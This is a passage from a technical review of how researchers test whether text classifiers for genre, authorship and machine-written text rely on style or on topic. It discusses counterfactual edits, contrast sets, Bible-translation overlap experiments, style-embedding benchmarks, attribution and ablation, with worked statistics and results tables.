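| Topic | 18 of 200 | 9% | 3 points | −2 to 8 |
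| Style | 44 of 200 | 22% | 16 points | 9 to 23 |
| Optimised attack | 120 of 200 | 60% | Not comparable | |

Subtracting the random rate allows for the damage that any five-word edit does. For two rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub>, each from *n* texts, the standard error of the difference is

√[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*n*]

For style edits the standard error is 3.4 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 16. The formula treats the two rates as if they came from different texts. They come from the same texts, so researchers can get a more precise interval by counting the texts on which only one of the two edits changed the label. If topic edits also changed the label on 8 of the 12 texts whose label changed under random edits, the interval for topic edits narrows to about −1 to 7.

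These results would show that the classifier responds to small changes of style, and more strongly than to equally small changes of topic. It could still be using topic, because the interval allows a topic effect of several points and five words are a small part of the evidence for a topic. By the formula above, detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability would take about 1,200 texts. Repeating the experiment with 20 changed words, and then with all the topic words changed, would show whether the effect of topic grows as more words change.

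The attack's 60% success rate doesn't show whether the classifier relies on style or content, because the attack could try hundreds of edits on each text while the other methods had one attempt. Its 120 successes could come from topic words, style words or damaged grammar in any proportion. Researchers could learn more by running the attack once with only content words and once with only function words, allowing the same number of changes, candidates and queries each time.

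The random edits should be about as noticeable as the edits they are compared with, and should replace words of similar frequency. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) tested four models on eight types of edit and found that models were less robust to the types they could easily learn to recognise. Random edits that leave obvious nonsense would therefore be a poor baseline for fluent changes of style.

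### Edits that change more than one property

An edit meant to change one property often changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, faced this problem when they studied reward models, which score the answers of language models. They told GPT-4o to change one property of a text and nothing else, but it corrected typos as well. Their solution was to have it rewrite the text again to restore the original property, and then to compare the two rewrites. If *R* is the score and the original text has the property, the estimated effect is

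effect = *R*(second rewrite) − *R*(first rewrite)

They tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. The opening letter should not affect the score, but typos should. One such review scored −7.6. The first rewrite removed both the opening vowel and the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score was again −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero.

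For genre, *R* could be the probability of a label such as Review. The side effects of rewriting cancel only if they are the same in both directions and do not interact with the property under study. For example, turning instructions into a first-person account may make them longer, and turning the account back into instructions may make it shorter. Changing a text's topic and then changing it back may also lose facts.

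*Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) discusses the same doubt about whether a language model can change only one property, and suggests having people check the results. It sometimes uses existing texts, such as five-star and one-star reviews, instead of texts edited by a model. This avoids artificial wording, but the two groups then differ in other ways too.

Larger edits change labels more reliably but make the cause harder to identify. *iFlip* (2026) describes a method that refines machine-written edits over repeated rounds of feedback. On average, its rate of changed labels was 78.8% higher than that of the methods it was compared with, and similarity to the original text was about 5% lower. If the feedback comes from the classifier under test, the method is another search for edits that change the label, so its success rate is as hard to interpret as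 the 60% above.

### Edits that should change the label

Researchers can also edit a text so that its correct label changes, and check whether the classifier's label changes too. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) call a group of such edits of one text a contrast set. They describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite", because those edits are meant to change the classifier's label while the correct label stays the same.

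In the bicycle example, "Scan the code and wait for the click" could become "I scanned the code and waited for the click". The topic is the same, but the sentence is no longer an instruction. A classifier that still labels it Instruction has failed to respond to the change in mood, tense and person. If the test used complete texts, an unchanged label would be direct evidence that the classifier had missed a difference in style. A successful attack cannot provide that evidence.

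Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write the edits without consulting a model, so that the set isn't shaped by one model's quirks. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them about genre, and scores fell by up to 25%. Their stricter measure, consistency, counts a set as correct only if the classifier gets every text in it right. A classifier that is right 80% of the time, independently for each text, would get every text in a set of four right only 41% of the time. Even high consistency does not prove that a classifier has learned the right rule, because no set covers every possible edit.

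Counterfactually augmented data uses similar edits for training as well as testing. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. The table shows the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT and a support vector machine (SVM) that used word frequencies, on 488 original reviews and their revised versions.

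| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The SVM did no better than guessing on the revised reviews when it was trained only on the originals. It had given high weights to words such as "horror" and "romantic", which describe the kind of film and which the editors left unchanged. Training on both versions removes the association between these words and one label, because they now appear with both. BERT lost much less accuracy, so the SVM's failure does not show how a fine-tuned model would behave. For genre, editors could turn a news report about hire bicycles into a review of them, so that "bicycle" would no longer be evidence for either label.

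Kaushik and colleagues also removed the passages that editors had changed and trained classifiers on the remaining text. The SVM and two other simple models still scored 58% to 60% on complete reviews, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the signal lay outside the edited passages. BERT scored 49%, so the remaining text did not help every model.

A review rarely has one obvious minimal edit. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average. The edits also left detectable patterns, since BERT correctly distinguished original from revised reviews 77.3% of the time.

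*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses a further problem, caused by incomplete edits. If several features determine a label and editors change only some of them, the unchanged ones appear with both labels and seem irrelevant. For example, editors might turn instructions into reviews by adding "I" and an opinion while leaving most of the commands in place. A classifier trained on these pairs could learn to ignore commands, which are a real sign of instructions. In a test, the same pairs would measure only how the classifier responds to the first person and to opinions. Editors therefore need to change all the main features that separate two genres, or change different ones in different texts.

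## What do tests that hold content fixed show?

Editing a text to change its style often changes some of its content too. Researchers can avoid this by using texts that already exist in several versions. If every version says the same thing, a classifier cannot use content to tell them apart, so one that succeeds must be using style.

The Bible is a convenient source because many people have translated it. In the King James Version, one verse reads "And God said, Let there be light: and there was light." The World English Bible omits the first "And" and puts God's words in quotation marks. A classifier that detects only the subject of the verse would do no better than chance at identifying the translation.

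### Bible translations with adjustable overlap

In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) used Bible translations to measure how far a classifier relies on content. They trained classifiers to recognise up to five English translations and kept two more for a later check. They left out near-copies of other translations and translations with obvious giveaways, such as very archaic language. They divided the text into chunks of five consecutive verses and put different chunks in the training, validation and test sets.

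The experiment varies how many chunks the translations have in common. If *S* is the translation and *C* is the chunk, the overlap is

α = 1 − *I*(*C*; *S*) / *H*(*S*)

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the translation before one knows the chunk, and *I*(*C*; *S*) is the amount by which knowing the chunk reduces it. For example, a dataset might have 100 chunks from each of two translations, with 40 chunks appearing in both and the other 60 from each appearing only there. *H*(*S*) is then 1 bit, as for a coin toss. Knowing the chunk identifies the translation for 120 of the 200 texts and does not help with the other 80, so *I*(*C*; *S*) is 0.6 bits and α is 0.4. In this design, α is the share of each translation's chunks that also appear in the other translations.

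Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large at six levels of overlap and tested each classifier at all six. The table shows accuracy at the same overlap as the training data and at full overlap, where content could not help. Guessing would score 50% with two translations and 20% with five.

| Overlap in training | Two translations, same overlap | Two translations, full overlap | Five translations, same overlap | Five translations, full overlap |
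|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 94.9% | 55.3% | 96.0% | 52.1% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% | 88.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% | 85.4% | 69.4% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 73.6% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% | 83.5% | 76.3% |
| 1.0 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

The classifiers that scored best on an ordinary test did worst when content could not help. With two translations, the classifier trained at zero overlap had learned almost nothing useful about style. With five, its score of 52.1% was well above guessing, so it had learned a fair amount, but much less than the classifier trained at full overlap. Partial overlap also helped a lot, and with two translations, sharing 80% of the chunks worked as well as sharing all of them.

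Higher overlap helped even though it made the training data less varied. Every classifier for two translations trained on the same number of texts, and at full overlap those texts covered only half as many different passages.

To compare classifiers fairly, Liu and colleagues also took each pair of overlap levels and tested the classifier trained at each level on the other. For example, the classifier trained at full overlap scored 87.4% at zero overlap, while the one trained at zero overlap scored 55.3% at full overlap, a difference of 32.1 points. Over all such pairs, the classifier trained at the higher overlap scored an average of 15.4 points higher with two translations and 8.5 to 12.7 points higher with three to five.

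### Which content did the classifier use?

The test chunks did not appear in training, so the classifier trained at zero overlap could not have succeeded by memorising which chunk went with which translation. It must have learned a broader difference in content that also held for new chunks. This difference probably came from the order of the text, because Liu and colleagues assigned the unshared chunks "sequentially". If the chunks were in Bible order, then at zero overlap one translation supplied the first half of the Bible and the other the second half, and the classifier could score well by telling earlier books from later ones.

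The results with two translations fit this explanation closely. The next table compares the classifier trained at zero overlap with a rule that labels all chunks from the first half as one translation and all chunks from the second half as the other.

| Overlap in test | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 94.9% | 82.2% | 63.8% | 56.2% | 55.1% | 55.3% |
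| First-half or second-half rule | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At an overlap of 0.4, the unshared chunks fill only the first 60% of the Bible. Most of the second translation's unshared chunks therefore come from the first half, where the rule gives the wrong answer. This would explain why the classifier's accuracy falls so fast between overlaps of 0 and 0.6. If so, part of the fall comes from the order of the chunks rather than the amount of overlap. The results at full overlap do not have this problem, because every test chunk appears in every translation.

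Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is limited because it counts only identical chunks as shared content. For example, it treats two neighbouring passages about the same battle as completely different.

They also measured how much information about content the classifiers retained. They took a classifier's internal vector for a chunk in one translation, passed it through a simple learned mapping, and looked for the nearest vector from another translation. This vector came from the same chunk more than 70% of the time after training at zero overlap, but less than 10% of the time after training at full overlap. The results were similar for the two unseen translations. All the classifiers started with plenty of information about content from pretraining, and training on shared chunks gradually removed it.

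### Swapping topics between authors

Few texts exist in as many versions as the Bible, but researchers who identify authors have found ways to control topic without parallel texts. They need to because people tend to write about the same things repeatedly, so a classifier can recognize an author by topic instead of style.

In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) used articles by Guardian writers. In each run, they divided 12 writers into two groups of six. The first group's training articles were all about one topic, such as politics, and the second group's were all about another, such as society. The groups swapped topics for the test. The design resembles Petrenz and Webber's reversal of genres and topics, except that six writers share each topic. A system that relies on topic will therefore tend to choose a writer from the wrong group, while one that captures style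 only weakly will also confuse writers within a group.

| Method | Right writer | Wrong writer, same group | Wrong writer, other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style measures | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
| Sequences of words | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% |
| Style measures and parts of speech | 79.6% | 8.4% | 12.1% |
| BERT, with its pretrained weights frozen | 33.1% | 19.9% | 47.0% |
| Guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

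The first two methods are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Random errors would fall in the other group 1.2 times as often as in the same group, because the other group has six wrong writers and the same group has five. The ratio is 1.4 for style measures, so topic had only a slight effect on their errors, compared with 3.7 for sequences of words.

An ordinary test on new topics may not reveal this difference. A method that built a separate BERT-based language model for each writer scored 71.1% on such a test, and a method that used part-of-speech sequences scored 71.0%. When the topics were swapped, the BERT method chose a writer from the wrong group 39.6% of the time, and the part-of-speech method did so 16.6% of the time.

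The poor result for frozen BERT is weak evidence about fine-tuned genre classifiers, because Altakrori and colleagues trained only its final layer, on about ten articles per writer.

### Triplets from the same conversation

Many systems learn style by comparing pairs of texts by the same author with pairs by different authors. As Wang explains, if the different-author pairs come from unrelated discussions, a system can tell them apart by topic. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, made this harder by taking the different author's text from the same conversation on Reddit, a discussion site. Machine-learning researchers call such an example a hard negative. Here is an invented triplet:

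- **Anchor:** "the new hire bikes are great, cant believe the first half hour is free"
- **Same author, another conversation:** "made that soup last night, didnt need the salt"
- **Different author, same conversation:** "The hire bikes are excellent. I can't believe that the first half-hour is free."

A system that measures content will put the anchor closest to the last text, which is the wrong answer. To match it with the soup, the system has to notice the lower-case letters and missing apostrophes. Training lowers the loss

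max(0, *d*(anchor, same author) − *d*(anchor, different author) + 0.5)

where *d* is the distance between the vectors of two texts. If the distances start at 0.7 and 0.2, the loss is 1.0. Training then pulls the two texts by the same author together and pushes the other one away. Once the distances reach, say, 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is zero and this triplet causes no further change.

Wegmann and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on 210,000 triplets, each with two texts by one author and a third by a different author. Depending on the version, the third text came from the same conversation, came from the same Reddit community, or was chosen at random. They measured AUC, the probability that a random same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a random different-author pair. Guessing gives 0.50. The version trained with random texts scored 0.77 when the different-author pairs in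 the test were also chosen at random, but 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. The version trained on same-conversation triplets scored 0.71 on the first test and 0.69 on the second.

Community membership alone could explain the score of 0.77. In the test data, 55% of same-author pairs came from the same community, compared with 2% of random different-author pairs. A rule that matched texts only by community would have an AUC of (1 + 0.55 − 0.02) / 2, or about 0.77.

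The same-conversation triplets make content more similar in the different-author pair than in the same-author pair. A system could learn another shortcut from this, treating similar content as evidence that two texts have different authors. Wegmann and colleagues think this did not happen, because their system scored about the same whether the different-author texts came from the same conversation or from anywhere. Some content cues also remain. If one comment in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another mentions "my wife", they probably have different authors.

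They then tested style against content directly. Given an informal sentence, for example, a system had to choose between a formal paraphrase of it and an informal sentence about something else. The original RoBERTa chose the matching style only 5% of the time. The best system trained on same-conversation triplets did so 42% of the time, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Accuracy varied widely around that average. The system chose the right style 69% of the time for formality but only 4% of the time for contractions, such as "can't" for "cannot". In a version of the test where content could not mislead it, it matched contractions correctly 99% of the time. It had therefore learned to detect contractions but gave content much more weight.

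### A benchmark for style embeddings

A style embedding is a vector intended to place texts with similar styles close together. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) introduced the Style Text Embedding Benchmark, which tests these embeddings on 96 datasets. The paper compared 40 models, including ordinary language models and embeddings designed to represent meaning.

Eleven of the datasets test whether a model can recognize style independently of content. A model has to arrange texts in the same stylistic order as a reference set, for example from informal to formal, while ignoring an extra text that matches the reference in content but not in style. In the simplest version, from Wegmann and colleagues, the model chooses between a match in style and a match in content. The next table gives selected models' scores on these tests and on four genre datasets, including CORE and X-GENRE.

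| Model | How its makers trained it | Content independence | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | Paraphrases that differ in style | 44.2 | 62.8 |
| CISR | Same-conversation triplets (Wegmann and colleagues) | 32.3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Predicting the next word | 29.1 | 41.4 |
| STAR | Matching texts by author | 14.1 | 68.7 |
| LUAR-CRUD | Matching texts by author | 10.6 | 65.8 |
| E5-large-v2 | Matching texts by meaning | 5.2 | 57.6 |

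StyleDistance learned from near-exact paraphrases, written by a language model, that differ in one of 40 style features. A version that relied on synthetic examples scored slightly higher on content independence, at 46.1. But the StyleDistance models had trained on two of the 11 test datasets. Without those two, StyleDistance's lead over CISR shrinks from 12 points to about 2, so most of the lead comes from this overlap. The order of the top models stays the same.

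A model can score high on content independence without being good at style. GPT-2 XL beat STAR on this measure, but it was little better than chance at identifying whether two texts had the same label, such as the same author. Its vectors probably represent content too poorly for the extra text to mislead it.

A set of authorship tests with three levels of difficulty gives clearer evidence. The task is to decide whether two neighbouring passages have the same author, and topic is a useful clue only at the easier levels. Jina-embeddings-v3, which represents meaning, had an AUC of 0.89 at the easy level and 0.45 at the hard level. STAR's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.58, while CISR's fell only from 0.79 to 0.66. Models that control for content do somewhat worse than the others when topic helps, but somewhat better when it doesn't.

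### When a dataset cannot separate two causes

These methods work only if the dataset contains enough combinations of the properties under study. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) examined whether detectors of machine-written Russian respond to the conditions in which a text was written, such as strict editorial rules, rather than to whether a machine wrote it. The dataset contained 1,079 machine-written and 803 human texts. Kirichenko marked 167 of the human texts as formal to see how often the detectors would wrongly label them as machine-written.

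The formal texts and the scientific texts in the collection were the same 167 texts. If a detector makes more mistakes on them, the cause could be formality, scientific vocabulary or something else about scientific writing. Statistical adjustment cannot settle the question, because no text has one label without the other. Kirichenko noticed the problem before calculating any scores and treated these comparisons as descriptive only. Adding formal texts from outside science, such as contracts, and informal texts about science, such as researchers' blog posts, would help to separate the effect of formality from that of scientific content.

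The source of the texts caused a similar problem. A classifier given only each text's source separated human from machine texts with a median AUC of 1.00. A classifier that used 22 style features had a median AUC of 0.997, but those features may have identified the sources instead of machine writing.

One comparison avoided both problems. Kirichenko had the same language model write two texts for the same task, one from a neutral brief and one from a brief to avoid typical signs of machine writing. Since a machine wrote both texts, human versus machine authorship cannot explain differences in their scores. With the second brief, average scores moved towards "human" for three of the four detection methods and towards "machine" for the fourth, which used a language model to judge the texts.

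### Can anyone separate style from content?

All these tests assume that style can change while content stays the same, and some researchers doubt that it can. Calling a friend "stingy" instead of "thrifty" changes one word, but it also changes what the sentence claims. Rivera Soto and colleagues accept that style and meaning may not be completely separate. Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* that researchers disagree about what style is, which is part of the difficulty.

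*One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that support these doubts. Mikros and Argiri found that many measures of style that should in theory be independent of topic actually vary with it. Jafaritazehjani and colleagues found it hard to change a text's style while preserving its content, and concluded that style and content might be entangled.

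Neither result proves that style and content are inseparable. Two properties can be correlated in ordinary writing and still vary independently in an experiment, as genre and topic do. The difficulty of style transfer may come from the limits of particular systems, since human translators have produced many versions of the Bible with nearly the same meaning.

The tests also work without perfect separation of style and content, as long as content is so similar across the labels that it cannot predict them. A slight change of meaning in one verse of a translation hardly affects the result. Such changes matter only if the translator makes similar ones throughout, because a classifier could then use them to recognise the translation.

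Miralles-González and colleagues' own method works without a sharp boundary between the two. A language model first rewrites each text *t* in a neutral style, giving *N*(*t*). To compare two texts, the method calculates how probable the second one is, given its neutral version and the first text as an example:

score = log *P*(*t*<sub>2</sub> | *N*(*t*<sub>2</sub>), *t*<sub>1</sub>, *N*(*t*<sub>1</sub>))

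The neutral version supplies most of the content, so the example mainly helps by showing a style. The score should be higher if the same person wrote both texts. On one collection of fan fiction, the method identified 89% of authors correctly, compared with 76% for STAR. The researchers do not claim that a truly neutral style exists, and asking for a plain paraphrase worked about as well. However, any content the rewrite omits can still affect the score.

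### From authors to genres

The methods of authorship research carry over to genre classification better than the results do. An authorship system should recognise a writer across genres, while a genre classifier should recognise a genre whoever the writer is, so evidence that helps with one task can mislead in the other. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modelled the styles of 40,000 authors and found that a single style best described only 21% of their author models. They also found that genre conventions affect how recognisable an author is.

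The features an authorship system learns may be of little use for classifying genre. When Wegmann and colleagues examined their best system, they mostly found typing habits, such as leaving out the final full stop or using a particular kind of apostrophe. They point out that these habits are also the easiest to spot, so the system may have learned more complex features as well.

Its usefulness also varies by genre. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, used the system to decide which of two continuations of a text came from the human author rather than GPT-4o. It was right for all 100 spoken transcripts but only 55 of 100 academic texts.

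In STEB, the models that were best at ignoring content were not the best at genre. STAR had the highest genre score, 68.7, but scored only 14.1 for content independence. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that STAR benefited from training on social media, blogs and books. It may also have benefited from links between genre and topic, since nobody removed these from CORE or X-GENRE. But topic cannot be the whole explanation, because E5-large-v2, which represents meaning, scored only 57.6 for genre.

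Researchers cannot hold all content fixed across genres, because a review has to judge its subject and a news report does not. A classifier that relies on these judgements is not using topic as a shortcut, since reviews on every topic contain them. A test for genre should therefore hold the topic and main facts fixed and vary the purpose.

Liu and colleagues list genre among the kinds of style that their Bible texts do not cover, but researchers could adapt their design by replacing verses with products. One classifier would train on instructions, reviews and advertisements for every type of product, and the other only on reviews of cameras, instructions for ovens and advertisements for bicycles. Both would then label all three genres for new cameras, ovens and bicycles. Neither would face an unfamiliar subject, so the comparison would avoid the main weakness of Roussinov and Sharoff's off-topic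 experiment, and a lower score for the second classifier would be good evidence that it had used topic as a shortcut.

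## What can be learned from inside the model?

Researchers can also examine a trained classifier directly. Attribution scores each word in a text by its contribution to the label. Ablation removes one kind of information, such as word order, and measures how much accuracy falls. Probing tests which properties a second, much simpler classifier can predict from the model's internal vectors. Each method has a weakness that makes it easy to mistake topic for style, or to assume that a model uses information it only contains.

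### Scoring the words in one text

The simplest attribution score, which TextFooler uses to rank words, is the fall in a label's probability when one word is deleted. It fails when two words supply the same evidence. Suppose a classifier gives the genre label How-to a probability of 1 if a recipe contains "ingredients", "preheat" or both, and 0 otherwise. If a recipe has both words, deleting either one leaves the probability at 1, so both get an attribution score of zero even though the label depends entirely on them.

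Integrated gradients compares the text with a neutral baseline, such as a row of blank tokens. As *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) explains, the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text and adds up the gradient along the way, because the gradient at the end point may be close to zero. For the input number *x<sub>i</sub>*, with baseline value *x′<sub>i</sub>* and classifier score *F*, the attribution is

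(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [∂*F*(*x′* + *t*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x<sub>i</sub>*] d*t*

A token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. In the recipe example, let *a* and *b* be the amount of each word present, from 0 to 1, and let the model's output be the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*. As *a* and *b* rise together from the baseline, the gradient for each word is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Each word therefore gets 0.5, and together they account for the output's whole rise from 0 to 1.

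The result depends on the baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a variant that blanks out only the word being assessed and keeps the others. In the recipe example, the score is then 1 along the entire path, and both words get zero again. Both answers are valid, since one method measures the effect of a word alone and the other divides the credit between words, but a reader who sees only one could draw the wrong conclusion. Explanations can also change when the text barely changes. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, tested seven methods and found several popular ones unstable in this sense.

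### Which words mark a web register?

To describe a whole genre, researchers have to pool the scores from many texts. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, did this for the eight main registers of CORE, using 38,760 texts and the base-sized XLM-RoBERTa:

1. Split the texts at random, fine-tune the classifier on two thirds of them, and use it to label the rest.
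2. Apply integrated gradients to the correctly labelled texts, and keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each.
3. Average each word's scores for each register.
4. Repeat the process 100 times, and keep only words that were selected in more than 70% of the runs.

The last step was essential. Before the filter, the top words for Informational description included "lollies", "verdant" and "gerald", nearly all of which appeared in only one run. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th. To collect 100 stable words for a register, the researchers had to go to rank 22,940 on average. No word for the Spoken register was stable enough to keep. The 100 classifiers had similar overall scores, with a mean micro-F1 of 68%, even though their top words differed. An attribution list from a single training run may therefore mostly reflect that run.

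| Register | Some of its top 15 stable words |
|---|---|
| How-to | how, recipe, ingredients, tutorial, preheat |
| Interactive discussion | faq, question, answer, forum, replies |
| Informational description | abstract, introduction, summary, dictionary |
| Informational persuasion | description, isbn, product, buy |
| Narrative | bundesliga, nba, playoffs, afp, reuters |
| Opinion | review, psalm, feminist, blog, thursday |
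| Lyrical | lyrics, poem, yeah, tonight, heaven |

Rönnqvist and colleagues sorted the top 100 words for each register by part of speech. They did the same for two simpler methods, an SVM trained on the same texts and tf-idf, which needs no classifier.

| Share of top words | XLM-RoBERTa | SVM | Tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 48.5% | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Proper nouns | 13.8% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Verbs | 16.8% | 16.0% | 30.1% |
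| Adjectives | 8.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| Function words | 12.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |

About 88% of XLM-RoBERTa's top words are content words and 12% are function words, here including adverbs and interjections. Rönnqvist and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tends to pick out topical words. But they did not classify the words as topical or functional, and part of speech is a poor substitute. "Question", "answer" and "replies" are content words, yet they indicate that people are talking to each other, whatever the subject. In an earlier version of the work, *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021), Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues say that the keywords reflect both topical and functional features, but they do not give the share of each.

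The balance also varies by register. None of the top 15 words for Interactive discussion names a subject, while nine of the 15 for Narrative are about sport. Those nine don't necessarily mean the model is using a shortcut, because CORE counts sports reports as narratives, so its labels partly depend on subject matter. The word "preheat" could be evidence of cooking, of a command, or of both, and its score is the same in each case.

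The way the method pools scores also favours content words. A word like "the" may add a little evidence in every text without ever reaching the top 20 in one. In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) calculated Shapley values, another kind of attribution, for a classifier of novels. The top words were mostly rare words and names when ranked by average score, but mostly the most common words in the collection when ranked by total score. The 12% is the share of function words among the strongest individual cues, and the classifier's overall reliance on function words could be larger.

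### Taking information away

Ablation measures the combined effect of many words at once. A researcher might test a classifier on these versions of a sentence from the instructions for hire bicycles:

- **Original:** "Scan the code on the handlebar and wait for the click."
- **Shuffled:** "the click handlebar Scan for on wait code and the the."
- **Content words masked:** "___ the ___ on the ___ and ___ for the ___."
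- **Function words masked:** "Scan ___ code ___ ___ handlebar ___ wait ___ ___ click."

If accuracy falls much more for one version than for another, the information missing from that version seems to matter more. However, masking the content words also removes the two commands, "scan" and "wait", which are part of the style, while masking the function words leaves them in place.

Hicke and Mimno carried out the most detailed ablations of this kind, on novels. They asked whether and how language models can recognise authors and literary genres from single sentences of 20 to 50 words. They used 81 novels by 27 authors to study authorship and 30 novels by 30 authors to study genre, with six each of fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. For every author and genre, they kept one novel out of training, because a classifier might otherwise recognise the characters and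 settings of particular books.

The best models, Flan-T5 XL and Llama-3 8B, chose the right author more than 50% of the time and the right genre more than 70% of the time. On novels left out of training, their accuracy fell to roughly 24% for authors and 50% for genres, about 6.5 and 2.5 times the rates expected from guessing. The drop suggests that much of what the models had learned was specific to individual books. The genre figure is rather uncertain because it rests on five novels, one per genre.

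### Has the model already read the book?

Even if a novel is left out of fine-tuning, it may have been in the model's pretraining data. The model could then label a sentence from *Dracula* as horror by recognising the book, without using the sentence's style or topic. Hicke and Mimno tested for this by asking the models, before fine-tuning, who had written each passage.

| Before fine-tuning | Llama-3 8B | Flan-T5 XL |
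|---|---|---|
| Named the author, authorship collection | 33.1% | 0.01% |
| Named the author, genre collection | 42.1% | 0.2% |
| Chose the genre from a list of five | 56.9% | 44.4% |

Llama-3 had evidently memorised many of the novels. It did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages, and it named Dickens for 88% of the Dickens passages. After fine-tuning, it identified only 44% of them (134 passages), all but one of which it had also identified before fine-tuning. Flan-T5 XL's results are better evidence about style, because it named almost no authors but still picked the right genre more than twice as often as chance. Its ability to identify genre therefore probably did not come from memorising individual books.

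### What the ablations of novels found

Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned the models on normal text and then tested them on altered sentences from the unseen novels. Removing capital letters or punctuation slightly lowered accuracy for authors but made hardly any difference for genres, and sometimes helped. Masking names lowered accuracy by an average of 9% for Llama-3 and 4% for Flan-T5 XL. Shuffling the words or masking all the stop words lowered accuracy the most.

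Stop words are mostly function words, but masking them also removes a large part of each sentence, so the resulting loss of accuracy may not reflect a reliance on style. Hicke and Mimno therefore masked the same number of randomly chosen words. Accuracy fell even further, by about another 8% for Llama-3 and 0.5% for Flan-T5 XL, so the stop-word result does not show that function words are special. Pronouns were a partial exception, since masking them hurt Flan-T5 XL's genre classification more than their number would predict.

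When the words were shuffled, Flan-T5 XL did worse than an SVM that ignores word order. Hicke and Mimno conclude that the model relies heavily on word order. That is likely, but the SVM's score shows that the shuffled words still contained enough information for a better result. Part of Flan-T5's loss must come from its difficulty with scrambled text, which was not in its fine-tuning data. Any ablation that produces strange text has this problem. Training a new classifier on the altered text would reduce it, although the new classifier might learn cues that the original had not used.

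A small drop in performance is ambiguous too. In the recipe example, removing "preheat" has no effect as long as "ingredients" remains. If removing punctuation barely lowers genre accuracy, the model may not have used punctuation, or other cues may have taken its place.

### Is genre style harder to describe than an author's style?

Hicke and Mimno then looked inside Flan-T5 XL, starting with its cross-attention weights, which determine how much each input word contributes when the model produces a label. They compared these weights across labels to find the most distinctive words for each author and genre. Stop words made up 26.5% of the distinctive words for authors and 23.7% for genres, and punctuation made up 16% and 12%. Pronouns were the most common kind of stop word for both. The differences between authors and genres are small, and a high attention weight does not prove that a word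 affected the label.

Next they compared how authors use the same words. They averaged the model's vectors for each word over all of an author's training sentences, then measured how far this average was from the word's average across the whole collection. The classifier did better on authors whose usage was more distinctive (a correlation of 0.57) and on authors who used words more consistently from one book to the next (0.66). They found no significant correlation for genres.

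The researchers conclude that authorial style is easier to characterise than genre style, probably because each genre mixes the habits of many writers. The ablations of capitals and punctuation support this, but the vectors add little evidence. With only five genres, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant, so the test would have missed a relationship as strong as the one for authors.

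The finding also concerns genres that differ largely in topic, since horror and science fiction novels share the same broad purpose and form. Hicke and Mimno suggest that broad topical trends may define these genres better than fine details of language. Reviews and instructions differ in purpose, so their styles could be much easier to tell apart.

### Reading properties from internal vectors

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the vectors at one layer, and trains the probe to predict a property such as tense. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe does well on new texts, the vectors contain information about the property.

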